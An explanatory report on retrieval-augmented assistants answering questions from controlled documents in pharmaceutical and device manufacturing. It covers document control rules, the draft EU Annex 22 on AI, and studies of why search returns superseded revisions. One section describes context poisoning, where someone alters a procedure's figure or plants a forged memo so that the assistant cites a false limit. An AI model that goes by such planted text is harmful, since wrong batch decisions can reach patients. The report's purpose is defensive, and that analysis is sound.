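# Outdated and manipulated documents in retrieval systems used for quality decisions

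## Controlled documents, retrieval systems and quality decisions

Companies that make medicines, medical devices and other regulated products work from controlled documents, which are procedures, specifications and similar texts that staff may use only in an approved, numbered revision. A controlled document might set how long a mixture may stand before the next step, or how pure a raw material has to be. Many companies now let workers ask a language model questions about these documents and get answers with citations. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from the documents when a worker asks a question, and the model answers from those passages.

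If the software retrieves an outdated revision, or a text that someone has altered or planted, the model can produce a fluent, correctly cited answer that is wrong, and someone can then base a product decision on it. Context poisoning is the general term for wrong or manipulated text reaching the model's input and changing its answer, whether or not anyone intended it.

### One procedure from draft to archive

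In an invented example, a medicines plant has a procedure that limits how long an intermediate product (material partway through manufacture) may wait before the next step. Plants set such limits because bacteria can grow in standing material, or the active ingredient can degrade. Revision 6 of the procedure allows 72 hours, and Revision 7, effective 1 April 2026, reduces this to 48 hours.

Revision 7 starts as a draft that reviewers may mark up but nobody may work from, and then goes for approval. Under the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the documentation chapter of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), authorised people should approve, sign and date every document that contains instructions. Each document should also have a unique identity, unambiguous contents and a defined effective date. The effective date is usually later than the approval date because the plant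 has to train its operators and change its forms. Until the effective date, operators keep working from revision 6, even though revision 7 has been approved.

On 1 April revision 7 becomes the document in force: the revision that is approved and effective on the date in question for the site and product in question. Revision 6 becomes a superseded document, one that was once in force and has given way to a later revision. The plant enters the change in its document register, the official list of revisions with their status, their effective dates and what replaced them. The 2011 chapter is thin here. It calls for an inventory of the documents in the quality system and leaves the contents of that inventory open. A draft replacement from July 2025, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, goes further: companies should control the issue, revision, superseding and withdrawal of all documents and keep revision histories.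 (PIC/S is an international body of medicines inspectorates.)

Revision 6 then goes into the archive. The European Commission requires a company to keep batch documentation for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer. The period for other documents, which would normally include a hold-time procedure, depends on the activity they support. But nobody can judge an old batch record without the limits that applied when the plant made the batch, so there is good reason to keep the procedure at least as long as the records. Under the chapter, a company should likewise keep raw process validation data at least as long as the records of every batch whose release relied on that data.

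### Kept, but kept out of use

Keeping old revisions creates a risk that an operator will pick one up and follow it. Rules for medical devices most directly address both the need to keep old documents and the need to prevent their use. Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, requires a company to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents (those that no longer apply) and to mark the ones it retains, according to a paraphrase by the consultancy site ISO 13485 Expert. The retention period appears in a form for observing auditors at work from MDSAP, a programme in which regulators from several countries rely on a single audit of a device maker. The form, *Witnessed Audit Assessment and Performance Checklist*, requires at least one obsolete copy to be kept for the lifetime of the device, and for no less than two years from the product's release. MDSAP's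 *Quality Management System (QMS) Assessment Checklist*, which covers the programme's own paperwork, likewise has items on archiving superseded documents and preventing their unintended use.

ISO 9001, the general quality standard for any industry, is broader and vaguer. Auditor Training Online's *Explaining ISO 9001 Clause 7.5.3 Control of Documented Information* quotes the 2015 edition as requiring that documents be available and suitable for use where and when people need them. ISO 9001 Expert, another consultancy site, lists access, retrieval, use, version changes and retention among the things a company has to control under the clause. A search assistant affects access, retrieval and use. A company that lets it search the archive has changed how people reach superseded documents, even if the files themselves are unchanged.

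The EU chapter does not expressly ban the use of superseded documents, but its other provisions have much the same effect. Companies should keep documents up to date, and each batch processing record should follow the currently approved formula and instructions. Before processing starts, operators should also check that the work station is clear of documents that the planned process does not need. This check works well for an old binder on a bench, but a search system that holds every revision side by side has no equivalent unless someone builds one.

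Anyone citing these clauses in late 2026 has to watch the editions:

- **ISO 13485.** The 2016 edition is the one that counts for devices in the United States, where the rules have incorporated it since 2 February 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).
- **ISO 9001.** The 2026 edition has replaced that of 2015, as ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* records. The consultancy site ISO 9001 Checklist dates publication to 16 September 2026 and gives holders of 2015 certificates until 30 September 2029 to move over. It expects very few certificates under the new edition before mid-2027, so most audits will rest on the 2015 clauses for a while yet.
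- **EU GMP Chapter 4.** The 2011 text is on its way out. Regulators had finished reviewing comments on the draft by April 2026, as Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference. The European Medicines Agency, in *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), set the last quarter of the year as its target for sending a final text to the Commission. Clause numbers will probably change: the rule on approval and effective dates is 4.3 in the 2011 text and 4.51 in the draft. Veterinary medicines have had GMP regulations of their own since 16 July 2026, though the requirements stay aligned, according to Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*.

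### From a question to a cited answer

Most steps in a RAG system happen before anyone asks a question. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026), an interview with a data-integrity consultant, traces the data from selection and ingestion through preprocessing, embedding and retrieval to generation. At ingestion, software reads the text out of each file. Preprocessing cuts that text into passages, often a few hundred words each, because a short passage matches a narrow question better than a forty-page procedure does. This can put the sentence with the 72-hour limit in one passage and the cover page with the revision number and effective date in another.

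A specialised model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The passages and their embeddings make up the retrieval index, a searchable copy of the document collection. Changes to the original collection reach the index only when someone updates it.

When a question arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding too, and the software scores every passage against it. A common score is the cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p it is

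cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on hold times is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1 and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on cleaning at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The software sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few. Some systems also use keyword matching or another model that reorders the shortlist. The score measures similarity of meaning and does not take revision status into account.

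The software then assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives. It contains the question, the chosen passages with a label on each, and usually an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite the labels. The user sees the model's answer with links to the sources. In the system that Köllisch and O'Connell discuss, users remain responsible for reviewing the source before they make a decision that matters under GMP. They need to check both that the source supports the answer and that the document applied on the day in question, because a correctly cited passage can come from a document that did not.

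### The decisions at stake

A quality decision is one that affects whether a company accepts a product or process. Many begin with a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or specification that the company has to record and assess. Deviation classification means deciding whether an event is a deviation and, if so, how serious it is. Companies commonly use grades such as minor, major and critical, and the grade determines how deeply they investigate.

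Batch disposition is the decision on what happens to a batch, in the simplest case whether to release or reject it. In the EU, a Qualified Person, an expert with personal legal responsibility, certifies each batch of a medicine before sale. Under the European Commission's chapter, all records should be available to that person. Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is the work of removing the causes of problems that have occurred (corrective) or might occur (preventive). For an overlong hold, the plant might fit the tank with a timer that has an alarm.

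An early mistake affects later decisions. If nobody classifies an overlong hold as a deviation, nobody investigates it, the Qualified Person sees a record with no deviation, and nobody installs the alarm on the tank.

Companies already use AI for this work. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European client whose tool read incident descriptions, proposed a risk class for each deviation and drafted the CAPA content. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low, including some that deserved a high rating. The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The fault lay in the training data, not in a document.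 Approvers would be in much the same position if the tool relied on a wrong document, because they would still see one plausible result at a time.

### Two batches held for 60 hours

Two batches from the invented plant show how much turns on the date. Both waited 60 hours.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the hold | 10 April 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
| Revision in force on that date | 7 | 6 |
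| Limit | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Correct finding | Deviation, 12 hours over | No deviation, 12 hours under |

Batch A is the simple case. The plant has to apply revision 7, and anyone who relies on revision 6 will miss a deviation.

Batch B is less obvious, because the plant investigates it in May. By then revision 7 has been in force for weeks, and an investigator who asks an assistant for the maximum hold time will, if all goes well by ordinary standards, get the current limit of 48 hours. Applied to Batch B, that limit produces a deviation that never happened. The investigator needs the superseded document, because the date in question is 20 March. (Whether the reasons for the shorter limit cast doubt on the older batch is a fair question, but a different one. It concerns the product's safety and not whether the operators broke a rule.)

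So the rule "use the latest approved revision" is not quite right. MDSAP's document-control procedure defines a controlled copy as a "formal copy of the latest, approved version", which is good enough for most people on shift. That definition fails for Batch B and, read literally, it also fails between approval and the effective date, when the latest approved version is not yet in force.

### Three routes to a wrong answer, and hallucination

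Suppose the assistant reports that Batch A's hold was within limits and cites a source for a 72-hour limit. One explanation is that the software retrieved revision 6, an outdated document with authentic text and signatures. This is stale-document poisoning, which is context poisoning by a genuine document that no longer applies. It can happen without an attacker if the index includes the archive. The mistake over Batch B also involved a genuine document, but one that did not yet apply.

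Another explanation is that a genuine document was altered. Someone may have changed 48 to 72 in the file of revision 7, or in the copy of its text in the index. The document number, revision and effective date would all match the register, and only the limit would be wrong. Alterations also happen by accident, as when scanning software misreads a digit. Under the European Commission's chapter, making working documents from master documents should not introduce any error. The chapter was written in 2011, almost certainly without embeddings in mind, but on any natural reading a retrieval index is a reproduction.

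Someone may also add a false document to the collection, such as a memo announcing a temporary extension to 72 hours or a "revision 8" that nobody approved. The register has no entry for it, but the search software will rank it like any other text unless someone has set the software up to check the register. A planted document is one that somebody added or altered to get a particular wrong answer, so the term covers the forged memo and the deliberate edit but not the misread digit.

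Hallucination is a different fault, in which the model invents text that no source contains. It might answer that revision 7 permits 60 hours with a supervisor's signature, when revision 7 has no such clause. A reader can catch this by checking the cited passage, but that check doesn't help when the source itself is wrong. Köllisch describes this limitation as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the technology cannot make up for poor source data. If the assistant answers from revision 6 that Batch A could wait 72 hours, a reader who opens the citation will find 72 hours on the page.

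## Deciding which quality decisions an assistant may inform

The company has to decide what people may use an assistant for before anyone configures it, because a wrong passage does far more harm in some tasks than in others. A trainer who gets revision 6 of the hold-time procedure while looking for background loses a few minutes, but if a supervisor gets it while deciding whether Batch A had a deviation, the plant may never investigate material that stood too long. European regulators have proposed keeping language models out of critical work, which would make part of this decision for companies, but they are now reconsidering.

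### The July 2025 draft

Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the EU GMP guide that covers artificial intelligence. During the revision of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems, the inspectors working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to give AI its own annex, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

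For critical GMP applications, the draft allows only static, deterministic models. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and a deterministic one gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Language models are usually probabilistic. The software picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

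The drafters present this exclusion as a consequence of the rule on determinism. An engineer could object that many language models have a setting that makes them take the likeliest word every time, which makes their answers vary much less. But the sentence names large language models without exception, and an inspector would probably hold a company to it. Repeatable answers would not help much with wrong documents anyway, because if the search ranks revision 6 first, a deterministic system will report 72 hours every time.

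Clause 3.1 calls for a detailed description of the intended use, including any erroneous inputs that might occur, and makes an expert in the process responsible for that description before acceptance testing starts. For a retrieval assistant, a superseded document revision is a predictable erroneous input.

The draft allows companies to use language models in non-critical work. Adequately qualified and trained staff are then always responsible for ensuring that the output suits its intended use, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. Companies may also consider the annex's other principles where they apply.

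So much depends on the meaning of "direct impact". The draft gives little support to a company that might argue an assistant never has one because a person reads the answer and makes the decision. The annex covers only critical applications, and its clauses 3.3 and 10.5 deal with models that give input to a human decision. The drafters evidently thought an application could be critical even with a person deciding.

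The exclusion may also cover only the part of a retrieval assistant that writes answers. The embedding model that ranks the passages is a trained model too, but it normally gives the same numbers for the same text, so it should meet both of the draft's conditions once its developers freeze it. On that reading, a company could test a tool that finds a procedure and shows the page, then use it even in critical work, provided no language model writes an answer from the page. The draft does not discuss retrieval, so this is an inference from its definitions.

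### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA's (2026) notes of a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked for a more flexible approach, including the possible use of language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position but warned that very detailed rules on AI might not be feasible because so much depends on context.

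Many stakeholders at an industry conference in April similarly objected to a categorical ban on any technology, Paris reported, and wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and the controls around it. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether they could base the text on how a model affects products and patients and how a company can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

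EMA took that question to an expert workshop. The first day, 30 June 2026, was open, and on 1 July the drafting group met in private to review the contributions. Much of the discussion concerned guardrails, which are controls that block, check or limit what a model produces. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page on the event, EMA asked for evidence that guardrails work, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. It asked how to manage uses where a deficiency is hard to detect but would seriously affect the patient. A correctly cited answer from a superseded procedure fits that description. EMA also asked whether Annex 22 needs its own wording on tampering or whether Annex 11 already covers it.

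EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations to lead all six topics on the open day. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the people presenting the evidence came largely from the side that wants the rule relaxed. On its event page, EMA says it expects a report of the experts' input.

Pharmaceutical Online noted that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. In its work plan, the European Medicines Agency aims to give the European Commission a final text by the end of December, and it had scheduled the inspectors group's last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November. The agency could meet its target and companies could still enter 2027 without a published final annex. For a company choosing uses for an assistant in December 2026, the published position is the July 2025 draft, which is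 not yet binding. Its passage on language models is the most likely to change.

### Arguments over the exclusion

These accounts of the consultation name nobody who asked to keep the exclusion. Some of the best reasons for keeping it come from a writer who doubts that it will survive, Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. Drapeau took four of the draft's own controls and showed how badly they fit a language model bought from a supplier:

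- **Independent test data.** The company cannot inspect what the supplier trained the model on, so it cannot show that the test cases were new to the model.
- **Explanations.** When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it produces more text, which may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.
- **Confidence scores.** The draft suggests marking a result "undecided" when confidence is very low. A language model's word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.
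- **Change control.** The supplier can alter the model or its hidden instructions on its own schedule, perhaps without the customer noticing.

These objections carry different weight for an assistant that answers from controlled documents. The one about test data is somewhat weaker, because a plant's internal hold-time procedure is unlikely to be in public training data and the answer should come from the retrieved passage anyway. The one about confidence is stronger, because when a model retrieves "72 hours" from revision 6, nothing in that clear text gives it a reason to report doubt. Supplier changes also matter, since a company's test of how its assistant handles two conflicting revisions is of little use once the supplier has replaced the model.

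People who want a risk-based rule answer that GMP has always dealt with variability. Drapeau points to human operators and to potency tests that use living cells, whose results vary. Companies control both with procedures, acceptance criteria and monitoring. Köllisch and O'Connell make the same comparison with visual inspection, which companies validate by statistical methods. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 offers a regulatory model for this approach. As Drapeau summarises it, the guidance sets out seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible for a defined purpose, rather than validating the model in general.

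On wrong documents specifically, the risk-based side seems right about where to draw the line. A repeatable tool that reads the wrong revision would pass the draft's test of determinism. So would a static, deterministic version of the European deviation classifier that under-rated one site, because that fault lay in the training data. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data, a remedy that also does not depend on the type of model.

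But a risk-based rule depends on evidence that the guardrails work, and EMA was still asking for that evidence in the summer of 2026. Until a company has its own evidence, the exclusion is a sensible default for the decisions with the worst consequences.

Drapeau thinks the outcome of the argument matters less than it might seem, because a qualified person will have to make the final decision under either rule. Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a company that tests a model less has to define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's performance and keep records of the review, in some cases for every output. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers this harder than testing the model, since most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. A superseded document makes it harder still, because even a diligent reviewer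 needs something on the screen to show that the revision no longer applies.

### Who answers for the output

The FDA has already acted on one company's use of AI. Its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, concerns a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told investigators that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents, and the FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

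The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. It said it did not know validation was required because the AI agent's output had never included this requirement. The FDA wrote that if production resumes, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

The letter is good evidence that the FDA will hold the quality unit responsible for AI output, whatever tool produced it. It is not a case of context poisoning. The FDA did not allege that the agents had retrieved an outdated or altered document, and the published text does not explain how the agents worked. AI was also only one of the problems. The investigators found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without microbiological testing. A warning letter addresses one firm and does not set a general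 rule, so this one does not establish that the quality unit must clear every answer an operator gets from a search assistant.

Omissions like the missing advice about process validation can also occur with retrieval. An assistant can leave out a requirement that nobody asked about or that is in a document the search did not return. Checking the citation will not reveal the omission, because the cited passage may be correct.

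In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded damages of about 650 Canadian dollars. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to distance itself from the chatbot and held it responsible for all the information on its website. People often cite the case as an example of a chatbot repeating outdated policy, but the decision does not support that account.

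The tribunal made no finding that the chatbot had used an old version of the policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the cause of the error remains unknown. The ruling is useful on the question of responsibility, although it concerns consumer law and a small claim. It also bears on how much a link to the correct text helps. That text was one click away, but the tribunal did not accept that the customer should have checked one part of the website against another.

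### Sorting five uses

The hypothetical plant can sort its possible uses of the assistant by what happens if the source is wrong, how likely someone is to notice, and who makes the decision. The last column gives one defensible policy while the draft remains in place.

| Use | If the source is wrong | Chance of noticing | Who decides | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hold-time procedure | The reader opens revision 6 | Good, if the page shows its status | The reader | Allow |
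| Summarise closed deviations about long holds | The investigator gets a skewed history | Fair, if the investigator opens the originals | The investigator | Allow, with links to each record |
| Answer "how long may this material stand?" | Nobody records Batch A's deviation | Poor, because the citation matches the answer | The operator or supervisor | Show the page from the revision in force on the date of the hold, with no written answer |
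| Propose a class for a deviation | The plant investigates too little | Poor case by case, better across many cases | The quality unit | Exclude language models |
| Propose batch disposition | Patients may receive a bad batch | Very poor, because earlier errors leave no trace | The Qualified Person | Exclude language models |

The hold-time question deserves more scrutiny than a company might give a simple lookup, even though it seems minor next to batch disposition. A wrong answer of 72 hours for Batch A leaves no deviation to review. The opposite error, for Batch B, is easier to catch because it opens a deviation, and an investigator can then compare the dates. Errors that hide a problem are therefore the main concern, and a simple lookup can produce them.

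Summarising old deviations carries less risk, but it can easily turn into diagnosing a cause. Drapeau distinguishes retrieving and summarising related closed deviations from using the same records to determine a probable root cause, which carries a much heavier burden of proof. Old reports also quote the limits that applied at the time. A closed deviation from 2025 may correctly give the hold limit as 72 hours, but an investigator should not take the limit for Batch A from it.

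Deviation classification has a built-in reviewer who may catch the tool's mistakes. If somebody reports Batch A's hold and the tool proposes "no deviation" based on revision 6, the person who reported it probably knows about the 48-hour limit and may object. By disposition, that opportunity has usually passed. If the tool reads a batch record that contains no deviation and proposes release, its proposal will match every document the Qualified Person is reviewing. The assistant can still save the Qualified Person time by collecting the records, provided it makes no recommendation.

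If the final annex adopts a risk-based rule, deviation classification is the use most likely to change, because the quality unit already reviews each case and can track the results over months. Written answers from the lookup might also become acceptable once the plant can show that the assistant reliably selects the right revision for the date in question.

A policy like this is hard to keep to because the same search box can serve all five uses. A supervisor who is allowed to search for procedures will eventually type "Batch A stood for 60 hours, is that all right?" The company has to decide in advance how the software should respond. The simplest option is to return the procedure in force on the date of the hold and leave the comparison to the supervisor.

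## Why retrieval returns superseded documents

Software can return the procedure in force on the date of a hold only if it accounts for when each revision applied. Similarity scores don't reflect those dates, and two revisions of the same procedure usually get similar scores for the same question.

### One number apart

Suppose revision 6 reads "The intermediate may stand for no more than 72 hours before the next step", and revision 7 has the same sentence with 48 in place of 72. A supervisor asks how long the intermediate may stand. The question doesn't include the number, because that is what the supervisor wants to find out, so it shares the same words with both passages.

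The two revisions also have nearly identical embeddings. Suppose the question is at (0.6, 0.8) and the hold-time passage is at (0.8, 0.6) in revision 6 and (0.79, 0.613) in revision 7. Revision 6 then has a cosine similarity to the question of 0.960 out of a possible 1, and revision 7 ranks first with 0.964. If the new number had shifted the embedding the other way, to (0.81, 0.586), revision 7 would have scored 0.955 and ranked second. The order depends on how the model happens to encode "48" and doesn't depend on the effective date.

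Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure. On average, the models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentences were synthetic and about finance, but nothing suggests that the models would handle hours better than percentages.

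Better numeracy would not solve the supervisor's problem, though. It would move the two passages further apart, but the question would still contain no reason to prefer 48 over 72. It might make the results worse when someone asks "Is the limit still 72 hours?", because revision 6 is then the closer match.

Asking for the current value doesn't help much either. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for, and stored every version as a sentence with the year kept outside the text. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions about the current value, and keyword search did so for 59%. The facts had about two versions each, so picking a version at random would have done roughly as well. In embedding search, 97% of the top-five lists held both an outdated and a current version, so the language model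 still had to determine which was current.

Murshed also tried sorting the top two results by date. This put the current version first for 93% of questions, up from 46%, but the outdated version stayed on the list. Sorting by date requires trustworthy dates, and it would still pick the wrong revision for Batch B.

Plain ranking does worst on questions about a past date. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a synthetic collection of 60 company policies with four versions each. Plain ranking returned a superseded version first for 35% of questions about the current value. When the questions asked for the value on an earlier date, it found the right version for 1 of 60. Adding a score for how well each passage fitted the date in question raised that to 43 of 60. Xu matched words instead of embeddings, so the exact figures may not carry over to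 embedding-based retrieval, but embedding a text does not add a date that the text lacks.

### Contradictions that resemble duplicates

A developer might hope to catch the problem earlier, when revision 7 enters the index. The software could compare each new sentence with the stored ones, notice a contradiction and retire the old sentence. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity scores are good enough for this, using 98 labelled pairs of sentences:

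| Second sentence | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds detail to the first | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884 to 0.986 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534 to 1.000 |
| Duplicates it | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489 to 1.000 |
| States something new | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408 to 0.615 |

Contradictions averaged slightly closer to the original than duplicates did. Yadav's explanation, that changing one value is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence, is plausible. But the difference is only 0.012 on 54 pairs with very wide ranges, so it is weak evidence that contradictions are generally closer. There is much better evidence that the two groups' scores overlap. Even at a cut-off of 0.98, the strictest Yadav tried, only 10 of the 15 pairs above it were duplicates. Software that discarded the other five as repeats would have lost new information.

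Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, meaning that a randomly chosen duplicate has a 59% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Random scoring would give 50%. Yadav describes the figure in the abstract as a comparison of duplicates with contradictions, but the results section applies it to duplicates against all other pairs. The study is small, and Yadav works for the vendor of MemStrata, the system the study recommends.

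MemStrata uses a fixed rule instead of similarity for this step. A language model first breaks each incoming statement into a subject, a relation and a value, for example "hold limit for the intermediate", "is" and "72 hours". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the rule closes the old entry, keeps it out of ordinary searches and records what replaced it. The old entry stays in the ledger, so a later version of the software could in principle answer questions about past dates.

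Yadav compared this with ordinary RAG on four sets of software facts. In each set, the old and new sentences differed only in the value, with no dates or words like "old" to show which was current. The table shows how often each system answered with the superseded value.

| Test set | Questions | Ordinary RAG, free to decline | Ordinary RAG, forced to answer | With the rule, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
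| Changes in program code | 30 | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20 | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Changed interfaces | 20 | 30% | 35% | 0% |

The rates in the third column are low partly because ordinary RAG often declined to answer, and its accuracy there was only 20% to 43%. When forced to answer, it did best on software versions, probably because a higher version number looks newer. When Yadav switched off only the rule, mean accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, which is good evidence that the rule was responsible for the higher accuracy.

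The answering model had only 7 billion parameters, but a stronger one would have had no more information to work with. A model used in a plant would receive sentences with just as little context if nobody had attached the revision number to each passage.

The rule itself is harder to transfer. It worked on tidy sentences with one value each, but procedures are full of sentences with more than one, such as "48 hours when refrigerated, 24 hours at room temperature". On free prose, the software extracted a usable subject, relation and value in only about 44% of cases. Its accuracy was 62%, compared with 74% for RAG with results reordered by a language model. Yadav reported this test in an appendix, not in the main comparison.

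The rule also treats the last document to arrive as current. If the plant loaded revision 7 on approval in March, the rule would retire the 72-hour limit before 1 April. If someone rescanned revision 6 in May, the rule would retire the 48-hour limit. A regulated company does not need to guess, because its document register already records which document replaced which, and when.

### What a correct set of results has to contain

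In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) works out what search should return when such a record exists. The argument applies to any field where a later document can formally override an earlier one, and it is most useful when the two look nothing alike.

Suppose the plant issues a change notice on 15 June: "Do not apply section 6.3 until vessel requalification is complete. Transfer each lot on the shift that produced it." The notice overrides the 48-hour limit in section 6.3 of revision 7 without using the words "intermediate", "stand" or "hours". We call the three documents 6, 7 and N, and treat each as a statement about hold time only, since the notice does not change the rest of revision 7.

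The supersession relation d → d′ links a document d to the document d′ that replaces it. The plant has 6 → 7 and 7 → N. The relation is transitive, so 6 → N as well.

The closure of a set of documents A is A plus everything that supersedes a member of A:

cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d → d′ for some d in A}

The active frontier of a set S contains the members that no other member supersedes:

front(S) = {d in S : there is no d′ in S with d → d′}

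If a supervisor asks about the hold limit on 20 June and similarity search finds A = {6, 7}, the closure is {6, 7, N} and the frontier is {N}. Bacellar proves that a set of retrieved documents is correct exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. It includes every document in front(cl(A)).
2. For every superseded document it includes, it also includes at least one document that supersedes it.

| Retrieved set | Includes the frontier? | A replacement for each superseded document? | Result |
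|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 7} | No | No, because N is missing | Fails |
| {N} | Yes | Yes, there are none to replace | Passes |
| {6, N} | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| {6, 7, N} | Yes | Yes | Passes |

Within this one chain, any set that meets the first condition also meets the second. The second condition matters for documents outside the chain. If a keyword search adds an old cleaning procedure to the list, the list must also include its replacement.

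The last row passes even though it gives the language model two limits that no longer apply. Bacellar therefore recommends giving the model only the frontier, because superseded text can lead to confident wrong answers. An auditor can check any product against the two conditions without knowing how its search works, as long as the product logs what it retrieved.

For the two batches held for 60 hours, the frontier has to depend on the date of the hold. Bacellar's definitions use one fixed collection, in which N is always the answer. The plant can adapt them by leaving out every document that took effect after the hold. This leaves {6, 7} for Batch A on 10 April, so the frontier is revision 7, and {6} for Batch B on 20 March, so the frontier is revision 6.

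### Replacements in different words

Similarity search will probably miss the change notice. If the search keeps only the five highest-scoring passages, it leaves out the notice whenever at least five others score higher. The passages on hold time in revisions 6 and 7 will score higher, and a training slide and a couple of old deviation reports may too. Each new document on the subject pushes the notice further down the ranking.

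Bacellar gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in a widely used software library is still unpatched. The report that disclosed the flaw matches the question almost word for word, while the note announcing the patch mentions a new release and a version number. The note ranked 420th in a collection of about 2,300 documents.

Bacellar's remedy has two stages. Ordinary search finds a relevant document, even an outdated one. The software then uses an identifier attached to that document to look up whatever replaced it. For a plant, the identifier would be the document number and the lookup would go to the register. Bacellar tested this on three sets of real document pairs and measured how often the replacing document reached the top five results:

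| Records | Pairs | Keyword search | Embedding search | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories and repair notes | 159 | 14% | 27% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings and later rulings that overturned them | 122 | 89% | 17% | 93% |
| FDA drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 0.4% | 6% | 77% |

The court results differ from the others because a ruling that overturns an earlier case usually names it. Keyword search can use that name, so it does about as well as the two-stage method, whose small lead is within the margin of error. People who write change notices can likewise make them far easier to find by giving the document number and writing "hold time for the intermediate" rather than referring to section 6.3.

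In the two-stage results, 97.5% is in effect how often keyword search found the original advisory. The data already linked each old document to its replacement, so the second stage could hardly fail once the first had found the right starting point. A plant would get the same benefit only if its register recorded every replacement, including change notices that override a single section.

The FDA test is the least convincing of the three as a model of supersession. Bacellar treats a recall notice as superseding the drug's approved label, but a recall often concerns particular lots and leaves the approval in place. The test still shows how badly search can fail when two documents share no vocabulary. The two-stage method fell short in this test because many drugs treat the same condition, so the first stage sometimes started from the wrong label. A plant with similar procedures for several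 products could expect the same problem.

Stronger search components helped little in the security test. A reranker, a model that rescores a shortlist, got the repair note into the top five for only 23% of questions, because it could not promote a note that was not on the shortlist. Larger embedding models did no better than small ones, and in one family they did worse. But Bacellar's claim that size is irrelevant goes beyond the evidence, since the largest model in the test had 335 million parameters, while Deng and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion.

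Nor is it enough to look up the newest document about the same item. Suppose one tank has three successive documents on hold time and three on cleaning. A lookup that sees only the tank number and the dates may return the newest cleaning procedure. Bacellar proves a worst-case ceiling for such lookups:

success rate ≤ R / κ

Here R is how often the first stage finds a suitable starting document, and κ is the number of separate chains that share the identifier (more exactly, the number of documents that share it divided by the number in the right chain). With R at 90% and κ at 2, the ceiling is 45%. A working system could do better because real dates and titles may give extra clues, but following the recorded replacement removes the need to guess.

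The theorems also assume conditions that a plant will not always meet. The collection must not change during a search, and the software must be able to determine with certainty which document replaces which. The documents must have a single order of precedence, but a company may have a corporate procedure, a site procedure and a temporary change that all apply to the same step. The question must also identify its subject, unlike "How long may this stand?"

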